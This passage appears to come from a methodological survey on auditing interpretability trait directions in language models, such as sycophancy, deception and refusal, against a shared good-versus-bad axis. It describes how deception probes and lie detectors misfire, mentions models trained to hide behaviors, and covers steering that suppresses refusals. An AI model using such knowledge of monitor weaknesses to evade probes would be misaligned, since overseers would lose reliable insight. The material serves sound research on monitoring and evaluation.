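In the agreement study, Vennemeyer and colleagues made all the praise excessive, for example by having the model call a mathematics professor brilliant for working out 18 − 12. Because they had no examples of deserved praise, their praise direction could represent praise in general, or even just positive words. The steering test can't distinguish these possibilities, because it scored whether the model completed "you are" with a positive adjective.

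Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, offer a way to fill the gap. They define excess praise as the praise in an answer minus the praise the situation warrants, with a minimum of zero. The warranted amount rises with the quality of the user's contribution and falls with the user's expected ability. "Great work!" is fine for a five-year-old who solves a simple sum but excessive for an engineer who does the same.

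The researchers fitted this formula to human labels, and it identified excessive praise in new answers with an AUC of 0.919. GPT-5.4 scored 0.700 when asked to judge directly. This gap matters for persona vectors because their examples depend on a judge of that kind. People also disagree about when praise becomes excessive. Two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less with the researchers (0.45), so a contrast set should use clear cases.

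Whether praise is excessive depends on the merit of the work, so varying only praise or only merit won't isolate excess. An auditor could take the difference in the model's activations between praising and not praising weak work, then subtract the same difference for strong work. This cancels the separate effects of praise and quality, leaving the model's representation of the mismatch between them, if it has one.

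### Harmfulness and refusal

Chatbots usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a direction built from those two groups could represent either harm or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, 2025) added harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They then checked whether the activations for these added requests resembled those for the refused harmful requests or the accepted harmless ones.

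Accepted harmful requests looked like other harmful requests at the last token of the user's request, but like other accepted requests a few tokens later, at the end of the formatting that precedes the model's reply. The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, though some of that separation may come from the difference in token position.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not be used to distinguish the two. Each request was therefore followed by a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

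A reader of the online summary by Zhao and colleagues objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal. The researchers replied that their refusal direction may just elicit words with a refusing meaning, whatever the context. If so, it may be closer to a direction for saying no, which would overlap with disagreement. They also found that harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did, which is some evidence against a single badness direction behind all judgments of harm.

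### What deception probes respond to

A good deception probe should detect kind lies without flagging harmful truths. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) came closest to testing this in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes on ordinary fabrications and tested them on answers to questions about whether a model knew how to carry out a hazardous task. In this test, falsely denying the knowledge was safer than honestly admitting it.

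In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, five kinds of probe, including a plain difference of means, had AUCs from 0.12 to 0.19, meaning they ranked the honest admission as more deceptive than the lie more than 80 percent of the time. A probe trained on similar answers reached an AUC of about 0.95, so the model did represent the difference. As in the invented example, this reversal would be expected if the deception direction contains a large valence component.

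The form of the answer could also explain the reversal, because false denials resemble refusals and the fabrications used for training do not. Moustafa and colleagues did better on this test with probes trained on lies of omission, which suggests that the form of the lie matters. But they didn't test valence, and most of the AUCs in Gemma-2-27B were between 0.35 and 0.54, closer to chance. The missing test is a false denial of harmless knowledge, such as how a card trick works. If probes also ranked those denials as less deceptive than honest admissions, the form of the answer would explain the reversal better than its valence.

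Harmless falsehoods produce the opposite error. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two published deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B on text that deceives nobody. Both probes wrongly flagged 87 to 100 percent of answers that were sarcastic, came from a game of "wrong answers only" or recited an actor's line. They flagged fewer than 36 percent of translations and paraphrases of deceptive lines. A general badness detector would be unlikely to respond to a silly claim about the Eiffel Tower, so these errors suggest that the confound is falsehood or performance, though sarcasm also has a negative tone.

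Other confounds are closer to what counts as good behavior for a chatbot, such as following instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) introduces a test in which the correct answer to a sum breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. In Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, with AUCs from 0.03 to 0.39. The exception scored 0.96 but ranked answers the wrong way round on other tests. The low-scoring probes had learned to treat breaking an instruction as dishonesty, presumably because the truthful answers in their training data were also the ones that followed instructions.

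The researchers largely fixed this by adding questions to an existing recipe based on true and false statements. In the new questions, the model had been told to answer wrongly, so the true answer was the disobedient one. They also added a third topic. The AUC on the formatting test rose from 0.105 to 1.000. It rose from 0.885 to 0.976 on false statements by characters such as flat-earthers, where the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt.

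Two thirds of the new training set still paired truth with obedience, so *r* was about 1/3, and a difference-of-means direction would still have included some obedience. von Klinski and colleagues used logistic regression, which can separate two factors unless they always change together. Some confounds remain unidentified. In Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe passed all three of their confound tests almost perfectly but had an AUC of only 0.171 on the role-played falsehoods.

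If two factors always change together in a contrast set, no method can separate them using that set alone. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this perfect aliasing. In one of its controls, the model was instructed either to lie or to tell the truth, but the inserted response stated nothing that could be true or false. The probes still separated the two conditions, so they must have been detecting the instruction.

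Even the wording of an instruction can introduce a second contrast. One prompt pair in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares a reliable source of truth with an unreliable source of falsehoods, so it varies reliability as well as honesty. Another pair describes both AIs as helpful, comparing a "helpful and forthright" AI with a "helpful and misleading" one.

Sampling honest and deceptive answers to the same prompt keeps the instructions identical. *Telling FIBS* (2026) took multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten and added a hint toward a different answer. It sampled each hinted prompt up to 16 times to get both an honest and a deceptive answer, which left 197 to 601 questions per model. The two answers share a topic and prompt, but the deceptive one always follows the hint and the honest one always resists it. Adding hints toward the model's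 original answer would produce honest answers that follow a hint, but deceptive answers that resist one would be rare.

### Checking a finished set

Equal numbers of examples in the four cells don't guarantee balance, because some bad answers are worse than others. People, or a judge that doesn't score the trait, should rate how good or bad each example is. Ratings in this invented set run from −3 to 3.

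| Cell | Average valence | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious deception | −2.4 | 64 |
| Kind deception | 1.2 | 58 |
| Cruel honesty | −1.4 | 41 |
| Tactful honesty | 2.2 | 47 |

Deceptive answers have an average valence of −0.6 and honest ones 0.4. This gap of 1.0 is much smaller than the gap of 4.6 between malicious deception and tactful honesty alone. The auditor could close the remaining gap by dropping some of the worst lies and the kindest truths. Length is a bigger problem in this set, because deceptive answers are 17 words longer on average and balancing valence has not corrected that.

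Gangloff's control with word statistics can be adapted to check whether the cells differ in topic or wording. If a simple classifier trained on word counts predicts the trait in new examples much better than chance, they probably do. Gupta and colleagues also recommend negative controls that share the trait's surface features but not the trait itself. For deception, these would include jokes, recitals and translations.

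As a last check, the auditor leaves cells out. They fit a direction on malicious deception and cruel honesty, which are both bad, and test it on kind deception and tactful honesty, then do the reverse. Suppose the first direction separates deception from honesty with an AUC of 0.95 on new bad examples but only 0.60 on good ones. It may be useful for detecting malicious lies, but the auditor shouldn't call it a deception direction.

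## Testing what a trait direction adds once the shared axis is removed

An auditor can't always balance the examples for valence. Evil has no good version, and a published direction may come without the contrast set used to build it. The auditor then has to test how much of the finished direction reflects something other than valence. One procedure subtracts the evaluative axis from the trait direction. Another leaves the direction unchanged and measures how much adding its score improves predictions that already use valence.

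### Subtracting the axis or adding the score

Let **t** be the trait direction and **v** the evaluative axis, scaled to length one. Projection removal subtracts the part of **t** that lies along **v**:

**t**′ = **t** − (**t** · **v**)**v**

The auditor then scores or steers with **t**′. If **t** and **v** have a cosine of 0.6, **t**′ has 64 percent of the squared length of **t** (1 − 0.6²).

Nested prediction leaves **t** as it is. The auditor needs answers that people have labeled as sycophantic or not, with a valence score *s*ᵥ and a trait score *s*ₜ for each, and fits two logistic regressions:

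Model A: log-odds of sycophancy = *a*₀ + *a*₁*s*ᵥ

Model B: log-odds of sycophancy = *b*₀ + *b*₁*s*ᵥ + *b*₂*s*ₜ

The gain is AUC(B) − AUC(A), measured on answers to prompts that neither model was fitted on. If Model A's AUC is 0.78 and Model B's is 0.86, the sycophancy score adds 0.08. For graded ratings, the auditor can use linear regression and compare *R*², the share of the variation in the ratings that each model predicts.

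The confidence interval for the gain should come from resampling whole prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. With ten answers to each of 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same prompt, the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 270 independent ones.

Replacing **t** with **t**′ would not change Model B's predictions, because the two scores differ only by a multiple of *s*ᵥ and the regression can adjust *b*₁ to compensate. The procedures can give different results when the auditor uses **t**′ alone, because directions at right angles can still have correlated scores. In the three-number example, removing badness from the sycophancy direction (4, 3, 0) leaves (0, 3, 0). If flattery and badness correlate at 0.5 across the answers, so will the new score and the valence score. The new score could then predict all kinds of bad behavior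 somewhat better than chance without adding any information to the valence score. Nested prediction measures only what the new score adds, so it is the better test for monitoring. An auditor who wants to steer without valence still needs **t**′.

### Why removing one direction seldom removes valence

Both procedures assume that **v** captures the model's valence, but removing the nine-story sentiment axis barely affected a newly trained probe. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. An axis built from stories may not line up with the difference between the average activations for good and bad answers in the auditor's own set, in which case removing the axis leaves part of that difference.

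Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. Let **d** be the difference between the good and bad averages, **μ** the overall average and Σ the covariance of the activations. For a two-class label, LEACE replaces each activation **x** with

**x** − **d** · [**d**ᵀΣ⁻¹(**x** − **μ**)] / [**d**ᵀΣ⁻¹**d**].

Suppose activations have two entries with equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, and good and bad answers differ only in the first. Ordinary projection sets the first entry to zero. LEACE sets it to half of the second entry, with both measured from their averages. This keeps the part of the first entry that the second can predict, which has nothing to do with valence because good and bad answers don't differ in the second entry.

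Removing one direction can thus be enough, but this is guaranteed only for linear classifiers on the data used for fitting. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the squared difference left on new data grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples, so a few hundred answers is a small sample for a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Later layers may also rebuild valence from what remains, so Belrose and colleagues erase a concept at every layer in turn, refitting each time on the activations that the earlier erasures changed.

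A method that deletes more dimensions can still remove a concept less completely. An older method trains a classifier, deletes the directions it relied on, and repeats. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove part-of-speech information from BERT. After 20 rounds and 360 deleted dimensions, a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE needed to delete only 17 dimensions to remove the information.

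Erasing parts of speech with LEACE at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while a method that ignores correlations between features raised it to 3.24. An auditor using the cruder method would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech, and could make the same mistake with valence.

### False gains from a noisy valence score

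A gain in nested prediction can also come from valence. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate how with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Both rise on hot days, and they correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, reduces it only to 0.33. Ice cream sales still seem to predict deaths after this second control because the ratings measure heat poorly.

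The same thing can happen with a trait direction. Suppose a "sycophancy" score contains only valence and noise, and correlates 0.8 with the true valence of the answers. Human ratings of sycophancy correlate 0.6 with true valence and are otherwise unrelated to the score. The score and the ratings then correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the auditor could control for true valence, the remaining (partial) correlation would be zero.

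A valence score with a reliability of 0.7 has weaker correlations with both. They shrink by a factor of √0.7, to 0.669 and 0.502, and the partial correlation becomes

(0.48 − 0.669 × 0.502) / √[(1 − 0.669²)(1 − 0.502²)] ≈ 0.22.

Adding the sycophancy score raises *R*² from 0.25 to 0.29, but only because the score is a second noisy measure of valence. Testing on new answers would not reveal this, because the score does improve the prediction.

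| Reliability of the valence score | Partial correlation of a score with no specific content |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 |

Collecting more answers makes the false result more convincing, because it narrows the interval without moving its center. Finding that both scores contribute also doesn't show that they measure different traits. Westfall and Yarkoni consider two measures of the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.8, where the trait correlates 0.5 with the outcome. With 300 observations, more than 65 percent of studies would find that each measure predicts the outcome independently of the other.

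They recommend structural equation models, which estimate measurement error along with everything else. A simpler option is to repeat the calculation for a range of assumed reliabilities. If α is the reliability of the valence score, the corrected partial correlation is

(α*r*ₜᵧ − *r*ₜᵥ*r*ᵧᵥ) / √[(α − *r*ₜᵥ²)(α − *r*ᵧᵥ²)],

where *t*, *v* and *y* stand for the trait score, the valence score and the human ratings. In the example, it gives zero for the correct reliability of 0.7 but 0.11 for an assumed 0.8, so a slightly optimistic assumption is enough to preserve half of the false result. Westfall and Yarkoni applied the method to a personality scale for honesty and humility. It predicted drug use beyond the five standard personality traits only if the scales had reliabilities of at least 0.78, and their estimated average was 0.74.

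An auditor can estimate how reliable a valence score is by scoring the same answers with two axes built from different texts and correlating the results. The estimate will be too high if both axes miss the same part of valence, for example if both pick up sentiment but not moral approval. The auditor will also need more data than usual. Westfall and Yarkoni estimate that, when the true partial correlation is 0.2 and the predictor overlaps strongly with the control, a study needs about 200 observations if the control is perfectly reliable, 400 if its reliability is 0.8, and 2,300 if it is 0.4.

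### Removing too much

Erasing valence can also damage the trait signal. He et al. studied this problem with images, but their proof applies to any activations. If two labels, such as valence and a trait, are associated, an eraser that makes the average activation the same for every value of the first label must either destroy the linear signal for the second or leave the first detectable among examples that share the second.

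In this invented example, 80 percent of the bad answers are sycophantic but only 20 percent of the good ones. A perfect sycophancy score gives 10 to every sycophantic answer and 0 to the rest, so bad answers average 8 and good ones 2. Erasing valence has to close that gap of 6 points. If it does so by lowering all the bad answers equally, the scores become:

| Answer | Before erasure | After erasure |
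|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic and bad | 10 | 4 |
| Not sycophantic and bad | 0 | −6 |
| Sycophantic and good | 10 | 10 |
| Not sycophantic and good | 0 | 0 |

The auditor will mostly need to tell bad sycophantic answers from good answers without sycophancy, and the gap between them has shrunk from 10 points to 4. If noise in the scores had limited the AUC for this comparison to 0.90 before the gap shrank, the formula from He and colleagues predicts a fall to about 0.70. Harmless flattery also now outscores harmful flattery, so the score depends on valence in a way it didn't before.

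He and colleagues avoid this by removing the difference between good and bad separately among examples with the trait and examples without it. They tested the method on chest X-rays, trying to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while keeping a collapsed lung detectable. The method recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE. For sycophancy, it would require examples of all four kinds in the table, as a balanced contrast set does.

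Controlling for the shared axis can't help when badness is part of what the trait means. Removing badness from a cruelty direction might leave a direction for causing pain, which would give high scores to dentists even when they aren't cruel. Valence alone would predict cruelty well, so adding the cruelty direction would improve the prediction only slightly, even if that direction measured cruelty perfectly. For such traits, a small improvement doesn't count against the direction, but the auditor should check that the direction ranks cruelty above equally bad things that aren't cruel.

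### Forcing personality directions to right angles

*Activation-Space Personality Steering* tested removing the overlap between directions for the Big Five personality traits. The cosines between these directions ranged from −0.55 (agreeableness and neuroticism) to 0.68 (extraversion and openness). Making the directions orthogonal weakened steering, but the paper doesn't report by how much. The researchers think this happened because the traits share structure that the model needs for coherent text, and removing it pushes the directions away from the model's natural activations.

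A follow-up, *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026), replaced the five directions with the closest set at right angles to one another. The cosines between traits fell to nearly zero, while each direction kept 83 to 94 percent of its original signal. A judge rated answers from 1 to 5 on every trait. The table shows the difference in ratings between steering up and steering down in Llama-3-8B, with side effects given as absolute values.

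| Steered trait | Effect on that trait, original | Effect on that trait, right angles | Largest side effect, original | Largest side effect, right angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Steering strength did not fall here, although the abstract says it can. It averaged 3.1 both before and after, and in a second model, Ministral-8B, it went from 2.4 to 2.3. Fluency did fall: for extraversion, the judge's rating was 3.8 when steering up and 3.6 when steering down, compared with 4.9 and 4.3 in the earlier study. Bhandari and colleagues again attribute this to the loss of shared components that fluent writing needs.

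The side effects hardly shrank, perhaps because making traits perpendicular to one another doesn't remove an axis they share. With the sign of neuroticism reversed, all ten cosines in the earlier study are positive and average 0.39. If all ten were exactly 0.39, each direction would have a cosine of 0.72 with the average of the five. Five perpendicular directions each still have a cosine of 0.45 with their average, so steering along any of them would still move the model along a common axis, though less. To test whether a shared axis causes the side effects, researchers would have to subtract that axis from every direction.

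Bhandari and colleagues also tried a sequential method that removes each direction's overlap with the ones before it. In Llama, steering toward conscientiousness or extraversion then had the opposite effect. They attribute this to the order of the traits, but subtracting overlaps can't reverse a direction. The more likely cause is the software routine, which can return a vector with either sign. An auditor who orthogonalizes directions should check the signs before interpreting the results.

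Other groups report better separation. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) retrains each trait's probe on activations already shifted by the earlier traits, instead of subtracting anything afterward. Its Big Five vectors were nearly orthogonal, and it reports independent control of several traits at once.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to make Llama 2 7B less sycophantic and warmer. The unsteered model scored 85.0 for sycophancy and 61.5 for warmth. Steering with ordinary vectors for both traits lowered sycophancy to 51.5 but also cut warmth to 30.0. When they first converted the activations to coordinates in which the two vectors are perpendicular, sycophancy was again 51.5, and warmth was 42.0 or 43.0, depending on the version of the method.

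That is still well below the unsteered model, and Ogasawara and colleagues think the two traits are partly inseparable. The new coordinates can't fully explain the improvement. In the version that adds a fixed amount to each coordinate, converting back gives the same result as adding the original vectors, so the amounts added must have differed.

### A harmful-versus-harmless axis on ten datasets

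A shared axis can also be useful. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They did the same with sycophantic and blunt characters, then averaged each character's activations and ran principal component analysis on the averages. The first component cleanly separated the harmful characters from the harmless ones.

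They then trained probes on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, using either the full activations or only the scores on the first three components. Probes using the three scores usually did better on datasets they weren't trained on, though they sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on. Components from all the characters together also helped many probes transfer between deception and sycophancy. The gains were largest where probes using the full activations transferred worst.

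A probe that transfers from deception to sycophancy must be using something the two have in common. That could be general badness. It could also be a lack of candor, since every harmful character shades the truth or tells people what they want to hear, while every harmless one speaks frankly. It probably isn't pleasantness, because the harmless characters include a contrarian and a tough-love mentor, and the harmful ones include a cheerleader and a people pleaser.

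Openly malicious answers would distinguish a badness axis from a candor axis. An answer in which a character frankly admits to enjoying someone's suffering should score as harmful on a badness axis but harmless on a candor axis. Mahadik and Skapars don't describe such a test or a comparison with a valence score. Their results therefore support a general monitor for this group of behaviors, but not separate measurements of deception and sycophancy.

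Some of the improvement may also come from using three numbers instead of thousands, which makes a probe less likely to overfit a small dataset. The paper controls for this with random subspaces and each dataset's own main components, so the gain over those controls matters more than the gain over ordinary probes. Individual results are also noisy, since the smallest test set has only 22 examples, which gives an AUC of 0.75 a standard error of about 0.11.

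### Sycophancy as a mixture of other traits

A sycophancy direction might be a combination of ordinary personality traits, rather than general badness or a trait of its own. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025) proposes this using HEXACO, a model of personality with six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. One suggested combination adds flexibility and sentimentality and subtracts inquisitiveness, which would describe someone who goes along with others out of sympathy and doesn't ask questions. Another adds liveliness and flexibility and subtracts fairness, which would describe someone who flatters to get ahead.

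In this early work, the researchers used 200 pairs of examples to build each direction, one for each trait and one for sycophancy, in four Llama and Qwen models with at most 3 billion parameters. The sycophancy direction had its highest cosine similarity with extraversion and a notable one with honesty-humility, but little or none with openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. The researchers had planned steering experiments but not yet run them.

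The result for honesty-humility is odd because, according to the scale's description, people with low scores flatter others to get what they want. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty makes a model more sycophantic, yet one of their recipes subtracts modesty. A shared style in the examples could also explain the similarity.

Nested prediction can test the proposal with one more step. The auditor predicts sycophancy from valence, then adds the six personality scores, and finally adds the sycophancy score. If the personality scores improve the prediction and the sycophancy score then adds nothing, the direction contains more than valence, but the six traits already cover the rest. As before, noise in the personality scores would make the sycophancy score seem to add information that it doesn't.

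### Combining the gain with the stability of the residual

A gain is easier to interpret if the auditor also knows whether the residual direction **t**′ is stable. To find out, the auditor builds the trait direction twice from different sources of examples, removes the same axis from both, and compares what is left. If the originals have a cosine of *c* with each other and *g* with the axis, the residuals have a cosine of

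(*c* − *g*²) / (1 − *g*²).

Two sycophancy directions can look stable mostly because they share valence. If they have a cosine of 0.80 with each other and each has a cosine of 0.80 with the evaluative axis, their residuals after removing that axis have a cosine of only 0.44.

The auditor should decide in advance what counts as a large gain and a stable residual. A gain should count as large only if it persists when the valence score is assumed to have its lowest plausible reliability. A residual should count as stable only if its cosine is clearly higher than those obtained with shuffled labels.

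| | Stable residual | Unstable residual |
|---|---|---|
| **Large gain** | The direction probably carries something specific to the trait. Report its score alongside the valence score, and test the residual for steering. | The score helps on these answers, but what it adds may depend on the source of the examples. Repeat the test on answers from another source, and don't steer with the residual. |
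| **Small gain** | The residual may track something else, such as length or style, or valence may already predict a trait that is bad by definition. Read the answers that score highest on the residual before deciding. | Nothing suggests that the direction measures more than valence. Treat it as a general warning, and don't name it after the trait. |

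## Testing whether steering one trait moves the others

Steering along a sycophancy direction might make the model more dishonest or hostile as well as more flattering, even if the sycophancy score predicts flattery better than valence does. To find out, the auditor has to steer along each direction and measure every behavior, including those the direction isn't supposed to affect.

### The cross-effect matrix

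The results go in a table with a row for each steered direction and a column for each measured behavior. Let *B*ⱼ(λ) be the average score for behavior *j* when the auditor adds λ times direction *i*. The cell for that pair is the change per unit of steering:

*C*ᵢⱼ = [*B*ⱼ(λ) − *B*ⱼ(−λ)] / 2λ

The auditor should also look at the effects of λ and −λ separately. If a behavior gets worse under both, the changes cancel in the formula, and steering is probably just damaging the model.

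The matrix of steering effects need not be symmetric, unlike a table of cosines. Steering toward sycophancy may raise deception, because false praise is a kind of lie, but steering toward deception may not change sycophancy. Cosines also don't reliably predict how much steering one trait changes another. Spillover between word scales was proportional to their cosine, but the nervous vector in *PERSONA* raised carelessness much less than expected from its cosine with the carelessness vector.

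Every row should use the same unit of steering, such as 5 percent of the typical activation length at that layer. The auditor should also compare directions at strengths where each changes its own trait by the same amount, since a direction that barely affects its own trait will usually have small side effects too.

In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two OLMo-2 models toward toxicity, sycophancy and two kinds of false answer. Stronger steering made the answers less coherent and less varied. A judge might well score rambling text as less sycophantic, so the auditor should use only strengths that keep coherence near its normal level. The coherence score must not penalize bad content, or the auditor will discard the answers they want to study. Deshpande and colleagues therefore used a separate coherence score instead of one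 for overall quality.

Two more rows are controls. The first uses random directions of equal length to measure how much steering in any direction changes each behavior. The second, which is the decisive control, uses a pure valence direction. If it changes sycophancy as much as the sycophancy direction does, the sycophancy direction is not specific to sycophancy. The auditor should run this control with both a pleasantness axis and a moral one.

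The numbers in this matrix are invented. They are changes in a judge's score out of 100 per unit of steering.

| Steered direction | Sycophancy | Deception | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 12 | 4 | −1 |
| Deception | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Toxicity | −1 | 5 | 14 |
| Valence (toward bad) | −2 | 9 | 11 |
| Random (typical size) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Across the rows, all three trait directions look fairly specific, because each affects its own trait most. The columns show how each trait direction compares with the valence direction. The deception direction fails this test, because the valence direction raises deception by 9 points, almost as much as the deception direction does. The sycophancy direction passes easily, because the valence direction barely changes sycophancy. Toxicity is harder to judge, because badness is part of its meaning.

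The deception direction may still contain a component that mainly affects deception. Suppose its cosine with the valence direction is 0.6 and the effects add up. Valence then contributes 0.6 × 9, or 5.4, of the 10 points. The other 4.6 come from the residual, which is 0.8 times as long as the full direction, so a full unit of the residual would raise deception by 5.75 points. By the same calculation, it would raise toxicity by only 0.5. The auditor should test this by steering with the residual, because real effects may not add up.

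### Side effects across safety behaviors

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) used 18 datasets to measure how steering one behavior affected others in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered the models to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less and to show less demographic bias. Of their five methods, two removed a difference-of-means direction, one added such a direction, and two added a principal component. They chose the layer and strength that worked best for each target, so their figures are total changes, not changes per unit of steering.

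They summarize side effects as the root mean square of the changes on all the datasets outside the target. The table gives this figure in percentage points, followed by the share of the squared change that was harmful.

| Steering goal | Social behaviors | Commonsense morality | Truthfulness | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer refusals | 12.9 (99%) | 9.7 (92%) | 6.6 (30%) | 0.9 (93%) |
| Less hallucination | 4.2 (62%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.1 (61%) | 1.1 (91%) |
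| Less bias | 3.7 (67%) | 3.4 (93%) | 3.1 (76%) | 0.8 (85%) |

The largest single effects were on the social behaviors, which are sycophancy, favoring the developer's own products, posing as human and trying to keep the user talking. These worsened by up to 76 percent. Suppressing refusals lowered commonsense morality by up to 26 percent. Steering against hallucination moved political views by as much as 25 percent to the right or 28 percent to the left, depending on the model.

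Steering a model to hallucinate less or show less bias had mostly harmful side effects. If one good-versus-bad axis controlled all these behaviors, the model's other behaviors should have improved too. The raw counts are less lopsided than the shares in the table: 515 results got worse, 343 got better and 132 did not change. Models that already do well on a test also have more room to get worse than to improve.

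Some individual results are harder to reconcile with a single axis. Suppressing refusals mostly improved truthfulness. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama toward better moral judgments, two of the methods also made it more biased. The side effects varied with the method and the model, which suggests many of them come from the particular direction rather than a structure all models share. Siu and colleagues measured sycophancy but never steered it, so their results don't show how steering it affects other traits.

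In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) steered models toward hallucination or sycophancy during training. In preventative steering, researchers add a trait's vector to the activations while they fine-tune a model on examples of the trait, then remove the vector afterward. Because the vector supplies the trait during training, the model's weights don't have to change as much to produce it. Tang and colleagues used this method on Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, and tested whether the models would carry out harmful requests.

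Steering with the hallucination vector made all three models comply with far fewer of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. The share that succeeded fell from 61 to 22 percent in Llama, from 72 to 4 percent in the smaller Qwen model and from 91 to 6 percent in the larger one. Most of this drop occurred at steering strengths where the models still hallucinated almost as much as before (over 96 percent on the trait score). The vector therefore affected harmful compliance more than hallucination, the trait it was built for.

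A shared badness component could explain this, but so could a tendency to answer instead of declining, which would lead a model both to make up answers it doesn't know and to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals, and the vector may have prevented some of that damage.

The sycophancy results favor the second explanation, because a general badness component should have made sycophancy steering protective too. With sycophancy steering, the share of harmful requests that succeeded stayed at 48 percent in the larger Qwen model and rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent in Llama. On another benchmark, XSTest, unsafe answers rose from 42 to 59 percent in the larger Qwen model but fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 percent in Llama. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes may be noise.

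### Changing a trait with a direction built for something else

A direction can change sycophancy without resembling the sycophancy direction. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took vectors for a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate from the library of roles used in *The Assistant Axis*. Each vector is the difference between the model's activations when it plays the role and when it acts as its usual assistant, so no examples of sycophancy were used to build it. They compared the role vectors with a targeted vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

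The test used philosophical questions on which the user had stated an opinion. The researchers measured, on a logarithmic scale, how strongly the model preferred the answer that matched that opinion. On average, the doubting roles reduced this preference 68 percent as much as the targeted vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98 percent as much in Qwen 3 32B.

The cosines between the role vectors and the targeted vector were all below 0.17 in absolute value. In Gemma, none of the three doubting roles had a negative cosine with the sycophancy direction, so steering toward them did not move the activations away from sycophancy along that direction. The reduction in sycophancy must have come from other directions. Steering one trait can therefore change another even when the cosine between them is low.

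The 98 percent result in Qwen is less impressive than it looks because random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy in that model, by roughly a third to a half as much as the doubting roles did. Random vectors had little effect in Gemma. Kelkar and colleagues did not include a valence direction, so some of the roles' effect could come from a colder attitude toward the user. The effect doesn't seem to come from disagreeing with everything, because Qwen still answered all 16 factual test questions correctly when steered toward the skeptic or the judge.

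Honesty steering provides evidence that different behaviors within one trait share a mechanism. Researchers built a single honesty direction for Llama 3.3 70B from 50 scenarios, each with an honest and a malicious instruction. Steering with it raised the model's honesty score from 53.6 to 81.2 percent on a test that pressures models to lie about facts they know. In a social game where impostors have to lie to win, steering the impostors raised their opponents' win rate from 49 to 95 percent. Using the direction also roughly doubled investigators' success rate at uncovering behaviors that other versions of the model had been trained to hide.

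These kinds of dishonesty have different causes, so the model probably uses something in common for all of them. That shared element might be honesty, but a general push toward good behavior could also make an impostor confess. Steering with the same direction restored honesty in a model that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, and cut its misaligned answers from about 41 to 24 percent. Steering with a valence direction of equal length would help show whether these effects are specific to honesty.

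### Three closely related bad traits

Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, which psychologists call the dark triad, are a hard case for any claim that traits are separate, because all three involve a callous disregard for others. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, looked for them in Llama 3.3 70B with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features from a model's activations. They steered with the three features that best separated a manipulative persona's answers from a kind persona's, rather than with one direction per trait. The features were labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

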